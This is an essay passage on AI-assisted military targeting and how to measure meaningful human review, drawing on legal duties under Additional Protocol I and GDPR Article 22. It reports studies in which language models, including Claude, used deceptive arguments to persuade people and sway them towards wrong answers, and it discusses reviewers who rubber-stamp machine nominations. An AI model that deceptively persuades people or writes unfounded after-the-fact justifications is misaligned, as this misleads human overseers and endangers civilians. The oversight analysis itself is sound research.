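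OpenAI has also claimed that the agreement locks in current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it doesn't, based on the published wording and Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, a later government could widen what the contract allows by changing the law.

More than 600 Google employees asked the company not to supply AI to the military for classified operations, a request broad enough to cover AI that recommends targets. Google has nevertheless agreed to provide its technology on classified networks, according to CSIS.

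### How far fluent text moves people

Several experiments from 2025 measured how well language models persuade people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The partner was either an older version of Claude or a person who could earn money by succeeding. Participants chose the answer Claude pushed 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans' did.

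Tailoring a message to its reader has had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans. But in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that personalisation mattered much less than how developers trained and instructed the model. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less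 accurate.

These findings come from quiz players and voters rather than targeting officers, and the models were all instructed to persuade. A model that summarises a file has no such instruction, but a request to "draft a nomination" comes close, because a nomination is a case for a target. Nominations are also full of specific facts. The nearest evidence from soldiers is the 2026 experiment with Israeli military personnel. They were reluctant to approve strikes recommended by software, but this reluctance disappeared once they received more detail.

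### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A careful analyst writes "probably" when the evidence is thin, and readers expect the same of a language model. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) tested that expectation by comparing the probability that models internally assigned to their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were correct. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal probability, which the default explanations had not conveyed, people judged the answers more accurately.

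Models have become more willing to admit that they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that common tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. The company's figures for two of its models on short factual questions show how much this can change:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
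| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one, but it was still wrong on more than half the questions it chose to answer. The questions were deliberately hard, and much stronger models have since replaced both models. The Pentagon has published no comparable figures for the models in Maven, so outsiders can't tell whether "high confidence" in one of their summaries means 95 per cent or 60 per cent.

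### Whether a written rationale helps the reviewer

A language model can write that a man was near two launch sites and loads a van in the evenings without anyone having looked at the map or the video. An analyst who wrote the same sentence would normally have looked at both, and people tend to treat a reasoned paragraph as evidence that someone did the reasoning. The paragraph also may not explain why the man is on the target list. If a classifier scored him and a language model then wrote up his file, the text is a justification written afterwards, and questioning the model only produces more text from the same file. Human Rights Watch warns that a reviewer in this position applies the law to a representation of the situation that they cannot test.

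However, a score of 94 gives the reviewer almost nothing to dispute, while a sentence stating that the man coordinates deliveries for a launch crew can be false, and the reviewer can ask which record supports it. The reviewer can also ask what innocent explanation would fit the man's movements. If a report mentions the bakery, asking this might retrieve it when the original question didn't.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions, with or without explanations and sources. The results partly support both views. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so fewer of their remaining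 errors would come with that warning.

Sources help only if the reviewer opens them and they lead to the original evidence. A link from "discussed a delivery" to the interpreter's note would show that the delivery was flour, while a link to last month's summary would not. A reviewer with an afternoon and access to the records is therefore probably better off with a written rationale than with a bare score. The US Army hopes each decision will take about a minute of one person's time. At that pace, the reviewer could read the rationale but not the records behind it. The bare score might then be safer, because nobody would mistake it for an analyst's work.

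## Measuring how much of the decision is left to the reviewer

An army could measure how much time a reviewer has. Researchers have also proposed ways to measure how much a person adds to a decision made with a machine. Each of these measures misses something, and under some of them a reviewer who checks nothing still gets a reassuring score.

### Levels of automation, stage by stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper gives a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the person gets no help, at level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited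 time to veto the option before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person.

In the case of the man with the phone, software does most of the first two stages, and his nomination as a target is a suggestion at about level 4. This description is more informative than saying a human is "in the loop" because it shows which parts of the process are automated.

But the scale describes a system's design, so an officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name is at the same level as one who spends five hours. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, suggests that armed forces place their actual practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency and track how they move along it. This could separate the two officers, but the spectrum has no units, so two assessors might disagree about where a practice belongs.

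### How much narrowing the software has done

The bit, a unit from information theory, can measure how much the software and the reviewer each narrow the choice of target. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Software that cuts a million candidates to 100 supplies log₂(1,000,000/100), or 13.3 bits of selection. A person who then picks one of the 100 supplies log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, so the software has done two thirds of the narrowing.

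Reviewers usually get one name at a time and say yes or no. If a reviewer approves 95 per cent of them, each decision supplies:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

For 100 names that adds up to 29 bits. Choosing those particular 100 people out of a million takes about 1,470.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this kind of calculation into a human share:

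human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the final action, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The human share is zero if the output predicts every action and 100 per cent if it predicts nothing.

They applied the formula to an imaginary weapon whose operator has their own evidence. The operator's share of the decision fell below 20 per cent once the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from everything else. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only veto it, but the model leaves out time pressure, which is the main reason to worry about a veto. The share rose when the operator and the designers weighed mistakes very differently. An officer who is far more concerned about wrong listings than whoever set the threshold would therefore have more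 influence on the result.

The human share also depends on which people are counted. Among nominated people, the software's output is always "target", so it can't predict which of them the reviewer will reject, and the human share is 100 per cent. Across the whole million, the human share for the same reviewer is about 2 per cent. An army could truthfully publish either number. According to *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper that discusses how to credit AI in mathematical research, a percentage split "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified".

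Bits also do not measure moral weight. A commander's decision to allow attacks on junior militants at home is a yes or no, so it counts for at most one bit, but it may determine more deaths than any reviewer's choices. A rejection counts the same whether the reviewer found evidence of a bakery or tossed a coin. Deciding every name by coin toss would raise the reviewer's share of the decision from 2 to about 13 per cent.

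Giving people a larger share of the decision can make it worse. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors and sorted rectangles into long and short. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. One system classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the other 87 per cent. The researchers made the task harder for half the students.

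| Student's own ability | System | Share predicted for ideal use | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

Students with low ability who used the better system kept nearly four times the share of the decision they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a similar loss in a task where one clue was a flickering face. The AI's predictions captured about 65 per cent of the available information value, while people captured about 15 per cent alone and only 30 per cent with the AI.

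In both studies the researchers knew how good the machine was. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a reviewer's share of the decision is too small or too large.

### Weight of advice

Another approach is to measure how far the software moves the reviewer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer first puts the chance that the man belongs to a launch crew at 30 per cent, then sees the software's estimate of 90 per cent and settles on 75. The reviewer has moved 45 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of zero means the reviewer ignored the advice, and one means the reviewer adopted it completely. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

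For yes-or-no answers, researchers use the "switch fraction". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. The reversals in Holbrook's drone experiments are examples of such changes.

Giving advice a high weight is sensible if the advice is good. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore looks only at cases where the person and the model disagreed at first, and calculates how often people accepted right advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. Calculating these rates requires knowing the right answer, which is easy for a quiz question, but it is hard to establish whether a suspected fighter is actually one.

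The software may also influence the reviewer's first estimate, because a reviewer who opens a nomination knows that the software listed the person in it, even if the screen hides the score. To prevent this, an army would have to mix the files of nominated people with those of others and hide which were which. Even then, the weight would not account for the software's role in choosing the nominated people for review.

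### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the rejections were correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about used cars, separates four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. The table sorts two invented sets of 1,000 nominations into these outcomes.

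| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations approved | 945 | 665 |
| Right nominations rejected | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 5 | 285 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

The override rate is the same, but the second reviewer approves 57 times as many wrong nominations.

Planted errors can tell the two apart. If an army slips 100 nominations that it knows to be wrong into each queue, the careful reviewer should reject about 90 and the inattentive one about five. The army also needs some nominations it knows to be right, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. With both, it can estimate the share of real nominations that are wrong:

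share wrong = (o − r) / (c − r)

Here o is the override rate, c is the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. For the careful reviewer, the formula gives the right answer, 5 per cent. For the inattentive reviewer, c and r are equal, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. That reviewer's rejections contain no information about the software's accuracy.

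Airports already test their screeners this way. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them on average. The scores also predicted which screeners would catch people sent through with real prohibited items.

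A reliability of 0.7 is too low for judging individuals. Reaching 0.9 would take almost 400 images by the formula that Buser and colleagues used. An officer who reviews 50 names a day, 3 per cent of them planted, would need more than two months to see even 100 planted names. An army could assess a team of 20 much sooner, since together they would see 100 in under four days.

A realistic false target file is also harder to make than a realistic X-ray image of a gun in a suitcase. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that even the fake images used in airport screening sometimes look unrealistic. A reviewer who can recognise the fakes will score well without checking the real files properly. The army must also make sure that no false file can reach a strike cell.

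A missed error isn't always the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that catching an error depends on both the overseer's ability and whether the error is detectable. If every reviewer misses a planted case in which the phone belongs to the man's brother, the file probably contains nothing that would reveal it. Planting several kinds of error would show which ones reviewers can detect from the available records.

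Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. People miss things more often when those things are rare, so better software could make reviewers worse at noticing its remaining mistakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added trials that contained one and gave feedback. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added trials. Planting phone mix-ups might therefore do little to help reviewers spot outdated addresses.

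US military analysts who estimate collateral damage must score at least 80 per cent in an examination before they start work, under a Joint Staff (2026) syllabus. The exam can't show how carefully they work five nights into a campaign. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) similarly distinguishes checking that overseers have been trained from testing whether they catch bad outputs.

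*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping, which takes fewer resources. The auditors would need evidence that was unavailable to the first reviewer.

### Minutes per target

Twenty people on duty round the clock have 28,800 person-minutes a day, or 28.8 for each target if there are 1,000 targets a day. At 1,000 targets an hour, the goal Probasco reports, they have 1.2 person-minutes for each. If an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander all have to look at every target at that rate, each of them has 18 seconds per target.

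The figure of 20 people comes from an exercise and the figure of 1,000 targets a day from the first day of the Iran campaign, and nobody has said that 20 people handled the Iranian targets. Interest in targeting at this scale extends beyond the US. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would leave a team of 20 with 9.6 person-minutes for each.

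No public source gives the time the required checks take. Joint Staff slides describe collateral damage estimation as "required on every target", but the published passage gives no duration. C4ISRNET's figure of under a minute is for handing a target over to a firing unit. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that one unit cut the time from intelligence to engagement from hours to minutes, but does not report how much of that time was saved on checks.

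The nearest substitute is the range of vetting times reported from Gaza, from three minutes to five hours. At 1,000 targets a day, three-minute checks would occupy about two people at any moment, and five-hour checks would occupy about 208. A team of 20 is therefore plausible if the checks take about three minutes, but not if they take about five hours.

An average can also mislead. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and take half a minute each. If 20 people review 1,000 cases an hour between them, they have 7.5 minutes for each of the other 100. If they review 1,000 a day, they have well over four hours for each. This is a fair defence of high tempo if someone can reliably tell the easy cases from the hard ones, but the school at Minab would probably have looked easy.

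Some of the work also happens before the day of the strike. RUSI says the scale of the Iran campaign was possible only because the United States had collated decades of data, and the time budget leaves out any checking done as part of that earlier work.

### What armed forces would have to record

Each measure needs its own records:

| Measure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Level of automation | Which software did each step, and who could change its output |
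| Human share | Numbers of people screened, listed and approved, with the threshold in force |
| Weight of advice | The reviewer's estimate before seeing the score, the score and the final estimate |
| Override rate | Every approval and rejection, the reason for it and what anyone learned later |
| Planted errors | Each planted file, the kind of error in it and the reviewer's response |
| Time per target | When the reviewer opened and closed the file, which records they opened and how many staff were on duty |

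Software could collect much of this automatically. Palantir's product sheet *Target Workbench* describes columns such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval" that show a target's status, so a program could log the time of each move between columns. The list of records opened also matters, because a file can be open while nobody reads it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes also measuring mental workload and the quality of people's interventions. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. Without outside review, an army could calculate its reviewers' share over whichever population makes it 100 per cent.

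The person's real identity is the hardest thing to record, because an attack on a house may leave nobody to ask and the army may have little interest in finding out. Without that information, the army can calculate how often reviewers disagreed with the software, but it can learn how often they were right to disagree only from the planted files.

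## The legal duty to take feasible precautions

Humanitarian law requires attackers to check what they are about to attack. The fullest statement of that duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. The article, as printed in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, makes no distinction according to who or what proposed a target, so an officer who approves an attack has the same duties whether the target came from an analyst or a program. No treaty, however, requires an army to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

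Most of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some parties to the Protocol have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command, which could exempt a junior reviewer. A speaker rejected that reading in remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), and assigned the precautions to whoever has the authority and practical ability to take them. On this view, a reviewer who can open the interpreter's note on the intercepted call must do so.

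The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC also finds rules on the conduct of hostilities in customary law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, traces the duty of precaution to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

### Constant care

Article 57 begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), explains that this duty applies throughout planning and execution, and that greater risk to civilians calls for more care.

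The duty of constant care covers operations and not only attacks, so it can apply to people who never approve a strike. For example, an officer who lowers a score threshold may add thousands of civilians to a target list without deciding to attack anyone. Doing that without asking who they are is hard to describe as constant care. But the duty has no measurable test, so a breach would be hard to prove on this ground alone. The duty also governs conduct during an armed conflict, so it may not cover a failure to update a target database in the years before a war. Once the war begins, the staff who use the database have to verify what is in it.

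### Whether software can do the verifying

Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) apply this duty to a fictional case from a British defence laboratory. A commander orders an urgent strike because an AI system recommended it. The system relied on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm.

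Sari and Evans see two lawful ways to rely on an AI system that recommends targets. The commander can let the software verify targets if it can meet the legal standard. Otherwise, staff have to review the output themselves. If the system is opaque, they may have to collect and reassess all the available intelligence by hand. Approving a strike without either form of verification would be "no better than flipping a coin" and could make the attack indiscriminate, which is a separate violation.

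So verification may in principle rest on software, but the conditions are demanding. Developers would have to turn "a high level of certainty" into a number, and Sari and Evans observe that there is no agreement on whether it should be 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A system that nominates people would have to recognise when a fighter is surrendering. Staff would have to monitor the system for declining performance. Commanders don't have to test it themselves and may rely on the people who did.

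It seems to follow that a commander must at least know how often the system is wrong, at the threshold in use and in conditions like the present ones, because otherwise there is little basis for trusting its output. Sari and Evans also require the commander to consider any other information reasonably available. If another database holds a report that the man opens a bakery at five every morning, a good success rate across the whole list doesn't excuse ignoring it.

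Dorsey and Bo (2025) are much more sceptical in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They examine reported Israeli practice and argue that systems described as aids have come to identify, select and nominate targets, and in doing so can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed distort the oversight meant to make these systems safe.

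The disagreement is partly about principle. Sari and Evans argue that legality depends on whether the required tasks were done properly, not on how many of them a machine did. They consider the line between supporting and replacing human judgement too fluid to be legally significant. Dorsey and Bo think that treating the software as a mere aid hides its effect on the people who are supposed to do those tasks.

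In practice, the two positions differ less than they seem to, because no army has published evidence that its targeting software meets Sari and Evans's conditions. For now, their view therefore mostly requires human review as well. They concede that reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed and raise doubts about the point of using the system. The check that B. described in Gaza, which confirmed only that the target was male, would fail under either view if nobody did anything more.

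An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, replies that people do more. Like the IDF, it says that AI is used only in early intelligence work, and that legal advisers later verify the factual assertions as well as the law. That would do much to satisfy Article 57 if the advisers had information to check the assertions against.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

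On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav procurement agency. A committee later reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, the ICTY, and its account shows that outdated maps only partly explain the mistake.

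An intelligence officer knew the agency's street address but had no map that showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations. None of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy in the right place. Reviewers then checked the coordinates on the target sheet and the information an analyst had entered in the database. The committee called this a "circular process". Very late in the process, an intelligence officer began to suspect that the building was the wrong one, but the concern did not reach senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

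The committee advised the prosecutor not to investigate. It held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

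This precedent suggests that criminal courts may do little to police target databases. If wrong information from another agency excuses a commander, wrong information from a program might too. The comparison isn't perfect, because a commander may have good reason to trust an agency, while trust in a program should depend on how well it has been tested.

The review also has limits as a precedent. The committee worked mostly from public documents and tended to assume that NATO's explanations were honest. It was looking for crimes, which it believed required intention or recklessness, not just negligence. A state can breach its duty to verify without anyone committing a crime, and the committee did not decide whether the United States had breached that duty.

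Its reasoning is also weaker where commanders knew their data were bad. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than accidental. If confirmed, the reported decision to bypass warnings before the Minab strike would be harder to excuse than the Belgrade strike.

The committee wrote in its review that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. A low error rate might therefore show that an army's precautions were adequate overall, which could help defenders of targeting software. But this is advice on judging a system of precautions after the fact, and it doesn't permit an attack on a particular person whose status is in doubt.

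### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption about the use of objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. If any doubt did, almost no attack would be lawful. Sari and Evans read the presumption as requiring a minimum level of certainty, with the circumstances determining how much more is needed. This reading is sensible, but it leaves the minimum undefined, so an army could set it very low.

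A well-calibrated score makes the doubt explicit. If the man with the phone receives such a score of 0.8, there is a one-in-five chance that he is not a fighter. An officer who sees that score and has time to look further but doesn't can hardly claim to have had no doubt. An officer who checks only for a woman's voice has effectively reversed the presumption of civilian status, because the man then counts as a fighter unless something proves otherwise.

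American lawyers long disputed that customary law includes the presumption. The Pentagon moved closer to the treaty in 2023, when it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### What counts as feasible when an army chooses its own speed

A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A patrol that walks into an ambush can't verify much before it shoots back, but Sari and Evans expect considerably more certainty from a headquarters that attacks planned targets at a time and place it chooses.

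Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse skipped checks by citing time pressure it created itself, for example by adopting an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification. This isn't settled law. Human Rights Watch cites a legal article by Dorsey and Bo rather than a court ruling, and an army could answer that the definition of feasible precautions includes military considerations such as striking faster than the enemy.

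Assessments of feasibility should probably consider where the time pressure comes from. If a crew is about to launch a rocket, the enemy has set the deadline, and an officer who acts on a single drone image may have done everything feasible. If the target is asleep at home and his name has come up because a superior wants more targets, waiting a day makes little military difference. Similarly, an army that gives 20 people a thousand targets a day to check can't easily argue that proper checks were impossible, because it could have used more staff or attacked fewer targets.

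The opening hours of a planned war are a harder case, because the attacker gains a real advantage by striking many targets before the enemy disperses. But the attacker usually chooses the date, so it can do much of the checking beforehand.

### Weapons, timing and the choice of target

Attackers must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Sari and Evans conclude that a system which only advises a commander is neither a means nor a method, so this duty doesn't govern the use of the software itself. The ICRC takes a broader view and treats software that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. Sari and Evans would call a system a method of warfare if its nominations led to attacks with no intervening decision. They don't address whether approving a nomination without checking it counts as a decision.

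Whatever the software's legal category, an officer must still consider civilians when choosing the weapon and time of attack. A program that ranks weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike doesn't account for civilians. Attacking a man at home rather than on the road is also a choice of method. Phone tracking may make him easiest to find at home, but that doesn't show it was the only feasible place to attack him.

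When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to select the one that endangers civilians least. In the town under rocket fire, destroying an isolated launcher might stop the attacks as effectively as bombing a flat. A system that recommends only people as targets would never present the launcher as an option, so the commander would have to ask for alternatives.

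### Whether proportionality can be a number

An attacker must refrain from an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sari and Evans point out that this rule applies only if the attacker expects some civilian harm. Software that wrongly reports an empty building can therefore lead the commander to believe that no proportionality assessment is necessary at all, so checking that report is especially important.

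In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey warns that decision-support systems may reduce the proportionality assessment to a calculation. She places them in a longer trend that includes casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher-level approval. The danger is that people treat this threshold for further review as the number of civilians they may kill.

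Sari and Evans agree with most of this, though they are more open to delegating legal judgements. They accept that no formula can weigh civilian lives against military advantage, because the two have no common unit and the answer depends on context. They would let software estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to affect, provided the estimate is reliable enough and the commander does the rest of the assessment. They would let software do the whole assessment only if the commander had absolute confidence in it, or understood, reviewed and accepted its exact reasoning.

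A commander can't judge whether civilian harm is excessive without estimating it, but the judgment also depends on the military advantage expected from the attack. Under a fixed limit of 15, an attack expected to kill 14 civilians would pass, even if the target were a junior militant whose death would change almost nothing. The law requires a separate assessment for every strike, and the IDF says its procedures do too. The reported blanket limits would not meet that requirement if officers applied them as described.

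An army also cannot justify a list's error rate by weighing it against the value of the real fighters on the list. The proportionality rule concerns incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians from an attack directed at something else. If software lists a baker by mistake and the army bombs him, he is the object of the attack, so the harm to him is not incidental. The duty to verify targets and the presumption of civilian status protect him, and both apply to him individually.

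### Cancelling an approved attack

The duty continues after an attack is approved. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This part of Article 57 can apply to a drone operator or a pilot, because it isn't limited to those who plan or decide on attacks. The IIHL speaker said precautions continue until the attack, and sometimes during it.

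The duty to cancel depends on a problem becoming "apparent", so an army that stops looking will seldom find a reason to cancel. The duty of constant care fills some of this gap. If new data push the man's score below the threshold an hour after approval, or an interpreter realises that the delivery was flour, the information has to reach someone who can stop the aircraft. In Belgrade, the officer's suspicion did not reach anyone who could stop the attack. In Gaza, according to the sources, there was sometimes no real-time check that could have produced such information.

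### The reasonable commander

Lawyers assess decisions about precautions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, including information the commander could reasonably have obtained. The standard allows for honest mistakes, but it also depends on what commanders regard as normal.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that routine use of AI will change what counts as reasonable conduct by a commander. If it becomes ordinary to approve thousands of targets rapidly, they fear, commanders who do so will look reasonable, and more civilian deaths will be treated as accidents. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also examines how the use of AI influences the law of targeting, rather than how that law applies to AI.

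The shift is plausible, but it could also go the other way. A commander in 1999 might have waited days for a fresh satellite image. If software can now fetch one in a minute, failing to look at it is much harder to defend as reasonable. The same technology can make hasty approval normal and thorough checking feasible, and the law doesn't determine which habit armies will adopt.

### A possible duty to use AI

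The duty to do "everything feasible" might include using software if it can spot civilians whom people miss. The ICTY committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly, but it left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. Dorsey accepts that AI can sometimes help protect civilians.

The argument is sound but incomplete without evidence that a particular system lowers harm in the conditions where the army would use it. Maven's supporters have published no such evidence. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, contrasts the promise of fewer errors with reports from Gaza that AI systems that recommend targets can worsen unlawful harm.

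Even with good evidence, the duty would be narrower than advocates of military AI might like. Article 57 requires precautions once someone is planning an attack, but it does not require an army to find more people to attack. It could therefore oblige a commander to run a program that looks for children near a house, or for signs that a naval building has become a school, but not to use one that nominates targets.

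### What the law already requires without a control standard

The law already requires much of what meaningful human control is meant to secure. A commander who relies on an AI system's target nomination must have enough information to justify trusting it, resolve real doubt in favour of the person targeted, and weigh the expected harm in each case. Someone must also be able to stop the attack. An army that gives its reviewers neither evidence nor the power to reject a nomination will struggle to meet these duties, whether or not its software is an autonomous weapon.

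The law is much less definite about who must do the work and how long it should take. One can read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not a human analyst, and Sari and Evans would allow machines to make legal determinations where no rule forbids it. Article 57 sets no minimum time per target and no acceptable error rate, and it doesn't require an army to keep the records an outsider would need to judge whether a check was feasible.

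States could settle some of this by publishing how they interpret their existing duties, as Sari and Evans want Britain to do. The law and ethics section of the Ministry of Defence's main guidance on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

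## Civilian law on human review of automated decisions

Banks, employers and public agencies also use software to score people, and their staff can end up formally making a decision that the score has already settled. The best-known legal response is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

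The EU's Court of Justice interprets this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

### When a reviewer counts

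Regulators don't accept that an organisation can avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) requires oversight to be more than a token gesture. An employee who routinely applies the software's profiles without influencing the result doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

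In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, and to log every override with the reason for it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that reviewers should have information the AI system did not consider, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output.

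An officer whose only check is listening for a male voice would fail this test even if he had full authority to reject the name. So would a reviewer at Minab who checked the school against the same database entry that had put it on the list.

The ICO has also found that organisations' descriptions of their own software can be unreliable. Many employers told it that their recruitment tools only supported decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the regulator's evidence suggested that the tools were in practice making the decisions, often with no meaningful human involvement.

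The German lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the article's prohibition doesn't apply to decision support if a person can review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and actually does so. One of his examples is software that merely ranks job applicants. This leaves civilian law with much the same difficulty as the debate about weapons, because a ranking can in practice determine who gets an interview even though a person formally makes the decision.

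### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

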